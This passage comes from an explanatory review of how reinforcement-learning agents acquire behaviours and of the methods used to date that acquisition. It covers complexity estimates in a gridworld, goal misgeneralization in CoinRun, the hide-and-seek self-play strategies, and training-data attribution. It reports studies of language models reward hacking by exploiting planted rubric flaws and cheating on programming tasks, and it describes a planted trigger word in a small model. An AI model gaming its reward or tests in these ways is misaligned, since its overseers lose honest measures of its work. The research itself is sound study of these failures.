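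The gap arises partly because the ideal learner compares every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient training holds one setting, changes it slightly after each batch and then discards the batch. The speed of gradient training also depends on factors missing from the formula, such as the learning rate. The theory may therefore predict the order of the phases, but not the training step at which each begins.

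The measured timing is not fully consistent with the formula even in direction. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of steps before the change from phase 1 to phase 2 as

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15h

where α is the share of episodes with random cheese positions, and h = 1/(1 − γ) indicates how far ahead the agent looks. The fit is very close, with an r² of 0.993. A smaller discount factor makes slow routes more costly, so phase 2 saves more regret and should come sooner, as it did. Elliott and colleagues also expect a larger α to increase the incentive to leave phase 1, but in the fit it delays the change. Going from 40% to 70% random positions adds about 200 steps.

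### What is proved and what is assumed

Elliott and colleagues proved the free energy formula for the ideal learner, under several conditions. The main one is that no possible trajectory earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting state. This holds in the mouse's grid, where nothing is random after the start and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a card game, where a lucky draw can earn more than perfect play does on average.

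A local optimum, meaning a policy that is better than any small change to it but not optimal overall, has to meet a further condition. The random error in comparing its regret with that of nearby policies must shrink fast enough as the policies become more alike. This has to be checked case by case, and it matters because phases 1 and 2 are not optimal. It is also doubtful that they are local optima, because if the mouse is just to the left of the cheese, even a slightly higher chance of stepping right would reduce its regret.

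The theorem also requires the network's output to be an analytic function of its weights, which roughly means that it has no sharp corners. The network in the experiment replaces negative values with zero, which creates such corners, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. This is probably the least serious gap, because smooth alternatives that behave almost the same way do meet the requirement.

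None of this proves anything about gradient training. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that true Bayesian inference takes too much computation to carry out in practice, although there is growing evidence that ordinary training also finds the kind of solutions Bayesian inference favours. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), ordinary training matched a Bayesian theory of how part of a language model develops, but this was partly because the researchers had filtered out runs that got stuck at poor solutions.

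For gradient training, the theory therefore predicts that regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and that complexity should rise at each drop. Either a steady decline in regret or a sharp drop without a rise in complexity would count against it. It would be worse still if agents regularly moved from a complex policy with low regret to a simpler one with higher regret as training continued. The theory passed these tests in the gridworld runs, but those cover one small environment and one type of network.

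In all 25 runs, estimated complexity gradually fell during phase 3, although the mouse's behaviour barely changed. The ideal learner would already have put most of its probability on the simplest version of the policy, whereas gradient training apparently reached a complicated version first and simplified it later.

### How reliable the complexity estimate is

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network of this size. Elliott and colleagues estimated it by starting from a checkpoint and repeatedly changing the weights at random, while pulling them back towards low regret and towards their original values. They then multiplied the average increase in regret by a constant:

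estimated λ = 1,000 × (average regret after the changes − regret at the checkpoint)

An estimate of 28 therefore means that regret rose by 0.028 on average, and an estimate of 329 means that it rose by 0.329. The second increase is nearly as large as the difference in regret between phases 2 and 3, so the changes were substantial, and the estimate is better read as a measure of fragility than as an exact coefficient.

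The method itself could also produce some of the staircase. Regret has an upper limit in this game, so a policy that already plays badly has less room to get worse. Elliott and colleagues showed that the estimate is not simply a linear function of regret (p = 0.0001), but this doesn't rule out a curved relationship.

A better test uses only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 are both perfect there, so they have the same regret and the same room to get worse. The complexity estimate still often spiked or changed direction at the transition. But it was much noisier than before, within and between runs, so it would probably miss some transitions and raise some false alarms.

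### Another explanation for plateaus

Plateaus can also arise without any trade-off between regret and complexity. A saddle point is a place where the error surface is flat but still slopes down in some direction, like a mountain pass. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks simple enough to solve mathematically, in which training stays near one saddle point and then moves quickly to the next. During each plateau, a new component of the solution grows steadily from almost nothing, so its arrival looks like a sudden jump. For example, a component that starts at a millionth of its final size and doubles every 100 steps takes about 2,000 steps to reach full size, but is below a tenth of that size for the first 1,660.

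Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the randomness of ordinary training does not fundamentally change these stages. Their networks are linear, so this is only suggestive evidence about game-playing agents. Starting training with smaller weights would be one way to compare the explanations in the gridworld. In the linear networks, smaller starting weights lengthen the wait at each saddle point, but the free energy formula does not include the size of those weights.

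*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that covers both explanations, adds that overall performance can change sharply without a sharp change in any one component. The parts of a new strategy may therefore begin to form before the score jumps.

### A warning without a description

The complexity estimate could help detect changes in a policy that don't affect its reward. In the corner episodes, the reward curve is flat across the transition from phase 2 to phase 3, so it doesn't show the change. Similarly, a score from normal CoinRun levels doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reach the coin or the end of the level.

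But the estimate's jump from 126 to 329 does not show whether the agent's behaviour involves cheese or corners. Elliott and colleagues knew what the phases were because they had examined the policies and defined each phase by its moves. Computing the estimate is also slow, taking about five hours on a graphics card for each checkpoint, compared with about three hours to train the agent.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), by the same group, uses a related but more specific measure. It estimates how the complexity of each layer would change if a given starting position became slightly more common in training. In phase 1, when the mouse ignored the cheese, most of the complexity was in the last two layers. In phase 2, most of it was in the layers that process the image of the grid.

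The measure also picked out two unusual groups of starting positions during phase 1. In one, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese is just below the top-left corner. In the other, the mouse starts at the left wall and the cheese is just to the right of that corner. To test whether these positions mattered, the researchers trained 100 agents without them. Only 67% reached phase 3, compared with 91% of agents trained normally and 89% of agents trained without the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner. So during phase 1, the measure had already identified experience that helped agents reach phase 3.

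The measure was less reliable as a guide to how the finished agent worked. The researchers altered the agents' activations to turn the mouse away from the cheese. They expected this to be harder for the directions the measure had singled out, and on average it was. But in one group of agents, the mouse was harder to turn away when it started to the right of the cheese or below it, even in 63 runs where the measure had not singled out those directions. An investigator who sees either measure jump would still have to compare the agent's play before and after, including in situations where the reward is the same, to find out what the new strategy is.

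## Experiments that change the reward or the environment

The most direct way to find out whether a training condition produces a behaviour is to change the condition, train new agents and see whether and when they learn it. In the gridworld, for example, fewer agents reached phase 3 when the researchers removed certain starting positions. A single new run is weak evidence, because agents that differ only in random seed can learn different things.

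### Designing the comparison

Suppose an investigator suspects that the maze agent fetches keys it doesn't need because every door in training was locked. To test this, the investigator trains two groups of new agents. The control group trains with all doors locked, as before, and the other trains with a tenth of the doors open. Both groups have the same network, learning algorithm, number of steps and list of seeds. Matching the seeds helps, but *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that common training software can give different results even when the seed is fixed.

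The investigator should write down what counts as the behaviour before training starts, since it is easy to find a threshold that separates two groups after seeing the results. The test might use 100 mazes in which the door is open and the key lies in the opposite direction. An agent passes if it goes for the key in at least 90 of them. The onset of the behaviour could be the first of three consecutive checkpoints that pass, so that one lucky result isn't mistaken for the onset.

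With few runs, even a perfect split between groups can be luck. If six agents are divided into two equal groups and three learn the behaviour, chance alone would put all three in the same group one time in 10. If five of ten agents learn it, the chance that all five are in the same group falls to one in 126.

An agent that hasn't learned a behaviour by the end of training might still learn it later. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this with language models that had cheated less by step 400 when trained on easier programming problems. Their cheating rates hardly changed when training continued to step 800, which suggests that the easier problems had reduced cheating rather than just delayed it. Incompetence can also hide a behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* points out that an agent that fails at everything has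 no opportunity to hack its reward. In the maze, the investigator would have to check that the agents trained with some open doors can still open a locked one.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers by self-play in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders get 1 point if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. No reward depends on touching a box or a ramp. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers cannot move, and neither team scores during that time.

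The agents nevertheless went through six stages:

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
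| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to learn the next one. A ramp is little use to the seekers until the hiders have a fort, so the opponent's current policy is a training condition. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth depends on a quirk of the simulator that lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it.

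The researchers dated the stages by tracking how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both before and after the seekers were released. The reward would have been a poor guide, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. This was probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. The dates are approximate; elsewhere, the paper reports that ramp defence takes 132.3 million episodes. The main experiment had three runs.

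Baker and colleagues then retrained agents in simpler arenas. Four of their settings form a neat comparison:

| | Random walls | No walls |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of one to three | 6 stages | 4 stages |
| Teams of one | 6 stages | 2 stages |

Team size apparently matters when the arena has no walls, but an experiment that changed only team size in the standard arena would miss this. The paper gives one result for each setting and no spread between seeds, so chance may explain some of the difference.

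The training setup, as well as the game itself, affected which strategies agents learned. With half the usual amount of experience in each update, agents reached ramp defence after a similar number of episodes, but with a quarter, training never converged. The critic, which estimates future rewards, normally received information about the whole arena during training. When it received only what its agent observed, agents did not get past ramp use with the same amount of computation.

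Changes to the reward affected both what the agents learned and how long they took to learn it. In one variant, hiders could also earn points by eating food while hidden, and each pellet they ate reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, this took 45 billion samples. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

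In another variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They pushed the seekers into a corner and boxed them in before they could move, whereas Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. A penalty for going near the walls mainly affected when the hiders learned this strategy. They learned it after 70 billion samples when the penalty applied only once the seekers could move, in half that time without the penalty, and in twice that time when it applied throughout the episode.

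### The coin or the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. They counted an agent as pursuing the wrong goal if it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end of the level. They counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so that they would not mistake poor play for pursuit of the wrong goal.

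An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level missed it less often than this baseline predicted, but that doesn't show that they were looking for it. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

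The coin is usually beside the end wall, so an agent might learn to go to the wall or just to keep going right. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went straight through every time. Yet its critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

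Langosco and colleagues found that placing 2% of the coins randomly made a large difference, but they didn't test any percentages between zero and 2%. *Goal Misgeneralization* varied the range of positions instead. Spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game with cheese as the goal, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

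Later work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that 2% is not always enough. They trained agents on three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

They also tested minimax regret training as a way to prevent this. Regret is the return an agent loses compared with the best policy, and the method is meant to make the agent's worst-case regret as small as possible. Suppose 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, and an agent with the wrong goal loses 0.5 of its return in each of them. Its average regret is only 0.005, which ordinary training may never correct, but its worst-case regret is 0.5. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Abdel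 Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is at most ε below the optimum on any mix of the available levels.

Real adversaries are less thorough than the ideal one. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, every version of the method produced the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible version, which edits levels as well as replaying them, worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when it estimated regret by comparing the agent's latest average return with the highest return possible on the level. The researchers' software calculated that maximum exactly. Without that calculation, the method had to use the best return so far on the same level. That estimate is unreliable in a game of keys and chests, because agents rarely earn a high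 return by luck when chests are scarce, and the flexible version did worse there than ordinary training.

### Planting a flaw in the reward

Reward hacking is hard to date because researchers usually know neither the true quality of an agent's output nor which flaw in the reward it is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the flaws themselves. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions in one set of runs and to answer health questions in another. A judge, also a language model, scored each response against a list of criteria called a rubric. A second judge looked for one planted feature and added a bonus:

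reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a particular layout. Testing each feature on both tasks gave eight settings. Control runs used only the clean score.

Wang and colleagues required two signals before they counted a run as hacking. The first was the average gap between the reward and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the responses earned the bonus. The second was the share of top-scoring responses that contained the feature. They smoothed both signals over five steps and paired each of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, they looked for the first step at which both signals reached their thresholds.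 The onset is the most common of these steps, and the earliest and latest give a range.

| Task and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
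| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The other two settings, blessing phrases in the instruction task and layout in the health task, produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced these features in those tasks, and that longer training might have led it to exploit them.

The researchers attribute the differences in timing to the odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones, using only the first 60 steps. If a feature appears in 20% of successful responses and 10% of the others, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. Within each task, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. This makes sense, because training that reinforces good responses also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. The order was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. But the researchers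 measured the ratio without controlling it, and they had only six settings, so another difference between the features could explain the timing.

In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after the hack's onset. The exception was the layout, which was harder for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked for each feature, the model produced the layout in only 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. This difficulty also explains why the layout's onset dates vary so widely.

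Onset can vary a lot between runs trained under the same conditions. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which language models learned to exploit loopholes in programming tasks. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheated, so its dates are not comparable with those in the table. When two groups of five runs used the same training recipe, their median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. If the runs of Wang and colleagues vary as much, the gap between steps 91 and 116 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between steps 68 and 478 would be hard to explain by chance.

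Deng and colleagues also found that a model that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the learning rate all affected when onset occurred.

### Rewards that carry no information

A reward can improve an agent even when it carries no information about the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a much-debated result in which random rewards raised the accuracy of a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Without the random-reward run, a researcher would naturally have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to feedback about right and wrong answers.

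Researchers disagree about the explanation. The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this account, in which training draws out remembered answers. Another possibility is that clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model, favours what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that training on random rewards with clipped updates mainly changes how varied the model's responses are.

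Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model trained first mainly on web text (pretraining) and then on selected material with more practice tasks (mid-training). They trained each checkpoint with 500 steps of reinforcement learning on computer-generated arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers in some runs and giving random rewards in others.

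Early in pretraining, neither reward helped much. Correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards added 0.5. By the end of pretraining, the model's starting accuracy was still only 2.5%, but correct rewards now added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards alone added 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

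They proved that the random reward cannot have taught the model which answers were right:

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

In this equation, R is the reward, C is whether the response is correct, X is the problem, H is the training so far, and I measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Training doesn't use the answer key, so replacing the key with a wrong one would change nothing. Any improvement must therefore come from what the model had already learned and what the prompts contain.

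The extra gain from correct rewards shows what feedback adds, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught arithmetic from scratch. The early checkpoint received the same feedback and barely improved, so the later one must have acquired something in pretraining that the feedback could build on. A small gain from random rewards doesn't show that an ability is missing either, since another training method might bring it out.

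Two further experiments narrow down the cause. In the first, the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, whether the responses came from the earlier checkpoint (4.5 points against 0.6) or from the later one (13.7 against 2.9). The difference must therefore lie partly in the model being trained, not only in the quality of the responses.

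In the second, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. This suggests that training brought out a way of answering that the instruction triggers. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already reach.

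The self-taught stage is also less distinct than its name suggests. Only four of the eight random-reward runs at the first mid-training checkpoint reached high accuracy. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Finding out which part of the mid-training material made the difference would require repeating mid-training without that part.

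### Cost and combinations

Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Langosco and colleagues' agents each took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor. At that rate, testing five conditions one at a time, with five runs for each and five for the control, would take about 900 hours, and testing every combination of the five would take about 4,800. Testing conditions one at a time could miss interactions like the one in hide-and-seek, where team size mattered only when there were no walls.

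The order of training can matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one goal first and then another. They tested each agent by letting it choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. If both goals were red, for example, the agent came to value red more and the second goal's shape less than it otherwise would. Reversing the order could change an agent's preferences considerably. But each agent had only one seed. A predictive model that ignored the order also did nearly as well as one that included it, so order explained only a small part of the overall variation.

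Such predictive models could reduce the number of runs an investigator needs. Brown and Young fitted a model only to agents with a single goal, and it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small language model and used it to predict the median onset of cheating in a larger one. Its average error was 11.3%, about half that of an estimate from five real runs. But the simulator covers only training recipes that use the same set of problems, so an investigator who suspects that the problems themselves are the cause still has to train new agents.

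## Tracing a behaviour to the experience that taught it

Retraining can show that locked doors make the maze agent learn to fetch keys, but not which of the thousands of episodes in the original run taught it this. Training-data attribution estimates how much each piece of experience contributed to a behaviour, usually from records of the run and without retraining. Because each experience occurred at a particular point in the run, accurate estimates would also help show when the agent learned the behaviour.

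### Removing one experience changes the next

In supervised learning, a model learns from a dataset collected beforehand. This makes one example's contribution easy to define as the difference between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the difference instead. Most of their methods assume that removing an example would leave the rest of the data unchanged.

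A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the maze agent first carries a key to the door in episode 900. Learning from that episode makes it slightly more likely to pick up keys, so it picks up more of them over the next thousand episodes and carries some of those to the door too. Without episode 900, many of the later episodes would have gone differently.

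*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals. In both, the experience still happens but the agent doesn't learn from it. Under replay, the agent receives the same later experience as in the original run, whereas under conditional intervention it collects new experience with its altered policy. When the data do not depend on the learner, the two give the same answer on average.

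For an agent that collects its own data, they can point in opposite directions. Rege proves this with a slot machine that has two arms, and a simplified version shows why. The agent starts with a 25% chance of pulling arm A, pulls it and wins. It then pulls once more, and this time both arms pay. The learning rule divides each reward by the probability of the arm pulled, so a win on an unlikely arm changes the policy more. With a suitable choice of learning rates, the results are:

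| | Agent learns from the first win | Agent ignores the first win |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pulling A on the second pull | 50% | 25% |
| Final chance of A if the second pull is A | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Final chance of A if the second pull is B | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Final chance of A on average | 50.0% | 26.7% |

The first win made the agent favour A, almost entirely by changing which arm it pulled next. An agent that ignores the win is only half as likely to pull A the second time, and its average final chance of A falls from 50.0% to 26.7%. Replay misses this effect because it holds the second pull fixed. Whichever arm that was, ignoring the win in replay raises the final chance of A, which makes the win seem to have turned the agent slightly against A.

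More replay results cannot close this gap in general. Rege proves that knowing how the altered agent would learn from every possible continuation does not reveal how likely it was to encounter each one. If the agent influences its future data only through its choice of actions, and the action probabilities are known, the investigator can recover the answer by giving more weight to continuations that the altered policy would have made more likely. However, this calculation averages over many possible continuations, and a training log contains only one.

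In the slot-machine model, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy never comes close to ruling out either arm. If the learning rate is also small, replay is a good approximation because one experience barely changes what the agent does next.

### Scoring the records of one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by considering one short stretch of training at a time. In each round of PPO, the agent plays with a fixed policy until it has filled a buffer with records (2,048 in the paper's game experiments), then learns from that buffer several times before collecting a new one. Within a round, the data are as fixed as in supervised learning.

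Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and an estimated advantage, Â, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average from that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The investigator first chooses a target function, which turns the question into a number that depends on the network's weights, θ. To find out which records made the agent more likely to take action a in state s, the target is

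f_action(θ) = log π_θ(a | s)

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. To find out which records helped the agent to earn more, it is

f_return(θ) = average of log π_θ(a | s) × Â(s, a) over the buffer

The second target rises as the policy shifts probability towards actions that did better than average. Hu and colleagues use it in place of the actual return, which varies so much between episodes that using it would make the scores very noisy.

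The score then comes from gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight, which shows how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases. Record i's score multiplies the target's gradient by the gradient of the record's own training objective, Lᵢ, and adds up the results over every update that used the record:

scoreᵢ = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇Lᵢ(θ)

This approach adapts TracIn, a 2020 method for fixed datasets. A positive score means training on the record moved the weights in a direction that raised the target.

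The score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. For example, if a network has two weights, the behaviour's gradient is (2, 1) and two experiences have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 3), then the dot products are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so the second experience ranks higher. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the product of the two gradients' lengths, which gives 2/(√5 × 1) ≈ 0.89 and 3/(√5 × 3) ≈ 0.45, so the first experience ranks higher.

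Both rankings are valid. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two experiences raise the target by about 0.02 and 0.03, so the second strengthens the behaviour more in that update. But the first is more specific to the behaviour, since most of the second one's gradient points in other directions. An experience with a very large gradient can have a high dot product for many unrelated behaviours. Hu and colleagues use the dot product.

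### How a behaviour forms

In the driving game Highway, Hu and colleagues studied how an agent learned to slow down when close behind another car by looking at the highest-scoring records in each round. They found three phases. At first, the top records came from almost any situation, and in them the agent either slowed down with a positive advantage or did something else with a negative one. Later, the top records came mostly from situations in which the agent was close behind another car. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the top records showed no clear pattern.

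To measure the change, they compared the scores of records from similar situations:

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ(Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here Iᵢ is the score of record i divided by the largest score in the round, and wᵢⱼ is larger when the two situations are more alike. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a squared difference of 0.01, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.64. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low. The same happened in Acrobot, a game about swinging up a jointed arm.

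The agent seems to have learned first that slowing down helps, and only later when to do it. If so, the method can date when an agent learned an action separately from when it learned the condition that triggers it. However, the evidence comes from only two games, and because the measure divides by the largest score, one extreme record can make all the others look alike.

The records that lowered the return most usually had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, they included moves away from the goal with a positive estimate and moves towards it with a negative one. Hu and colleagues re-estimated the advantages by averaging many simulated games and found that the original estimates for many of the worst records had the wrong sign.

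### Filtering out harmful records

If the scores are right, removing the harmful records should speed up learning. In Hu and colleagues' filtering algorithm, the agent fills its buffer as usual. The program then scores every record against the return target and drops some of those with negative scores, and PPO trains the policy on the rest. The improved policy collects the next buffer.

Across six games, the filtered agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match the best performance of ordinary PPO. Scoring took little time, and the running time to reach that level fell by at least 29% in every game. Agents that dropped a similar number of records at random did worse than ordinary PPO. In a test where PPO trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter.

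These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Hu and colleagues tried several filtering rates and reported the best one for each game, with three seeds. In LunarLander, dropping an eighth of the negative records reduced the number of rounds needed by 28.2% on average, but dropping all of them reduced it by only 8.9%. The effects of individual records aren't additive, so removing many at once can do harm even if removing any one of them would help.

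The method is also somewhat circular, since its return target uses the same advantage estimates that it finds to be faulty. It works as long as most of the estimates are good enough for PPO to improve. In a round of Highway where ordinary PPO got worse, filtering made the result even worse.

Faster learning is good evidence that the return scores identify unhelpful records, but it provides little evidence about the action scores, which an investigator would use to explain a particular behaviour. Hu and colleagues did not test whether removing the top records for slowing down would stop the agent from learning to slow down. They also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the scores leave out everything that happens after the round.

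### Following an effect across rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed a record's effects into later rounds and found that some LunarLander records looked harmful in the short term but helped the agent in the long run. Scores based on one round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

Their method aims to estimate a leave-one-out effect:

RL-LOO(z) = f(final weights without z) − f(final weights)

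Here z is one use of a record in one update. After the removal, training continues with new data from the altered policy, so the definition corresponds to Rege's conditional intervention rather than to replay. For f, Liu and colleagues use the return target with its sign reversed, so a negative result means the agent would have done better without the record.

They estimate this effect by tracking Δ, the small change in the weights that removing the record causes. At each later update,

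new Δ = A × (current Δ) + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

The first term is the optimisation effect: a change in the weights alters the next update even if the data stay the same. The second is the sampling effect: different weights at the start of the round lead the agent to collect different data. (B is zero for the rest of the round in which the removal happens, because the agent has already collected that data.)

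Suppose a network has one weight, which is updated once per round, A is always 0.9, and removing the record changes the weight by 0.010. With no sampling effect (B = 0), the change shrinks to 0.010 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.0059, after five rounds. If B is always 0.05, each round multiplies the change by 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, which leaves about 0.0077. In a real network A and B are large matrices, but a single backward pass through the recorded training run can score all its records.

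Liu and colleagues proved that the sampling effect stays relatively small if the learning rate is low and the rate decreases from round to round. They then tested the method on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each of 100 random sets of 4,096 records from two rounds of training, they retrained 32 times without the set and compared the actual effect with the predicted one. They measured the agreement by rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the method put the sets in exactly the right order.

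| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF clearly beats TracIn here, and the sampling effect makes no visible difference. But even the best correlations are weak, so an investigator who used these scores to choose between two sets of experience would often choose the wrong one.

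A second test removed single records in FrozenLake and measured the effects over two rounds, using 256 retraining runs. The full method, which allows for changes in the data, had the highest correlation with the measured effects, at 0.69. TracIn had a correlation of 0.54, and the version without the sampling effect had 0.46. These last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so their order could be due to chance. FrozenLake used a higher learning rate than the robot tasks, which fits Rege's analysis.

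For filtering, Liu and colleagues nevertheless chose the version without the sampling effect, because it takes less computation. Their program trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records, removes some of the worst, returns to the starting policy and trains again on the remaining records. Across six tasks, this reduced the data needed to match ordinary PPO by about 43% on average. Scoring and retraining increased each round's computing time by 62% to 128%, so in Ant and FrozenLake the filtered agents took longer overall to reach the same performance.

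The filter relies on replay because the second pass uses the old recordings, although the definition behind the filter doesn't require replay. Like Hu and colleagues' filter, it shows that the scores can improve training, but it doesn't show that they can explain a behaviour.

### A planted behaviour with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour whose cause was known: answering prompts that contained the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten worked examples first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a tendency to do this. The model then trained for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of its responses were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the responses that earned the bonus.

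Nautiyal had checked in a similar earlier experiment that such responses teach the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts on which the model produced QZXBT by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the seed. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

Each attribution method then picked as many responses as had earned the bonus. The table shows the share of each method's picks that were correct.

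| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| A version of TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The third row makes the first two methods' results less impressive. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without using the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. On two of the three seeds, it beat every method that used the behaviour.

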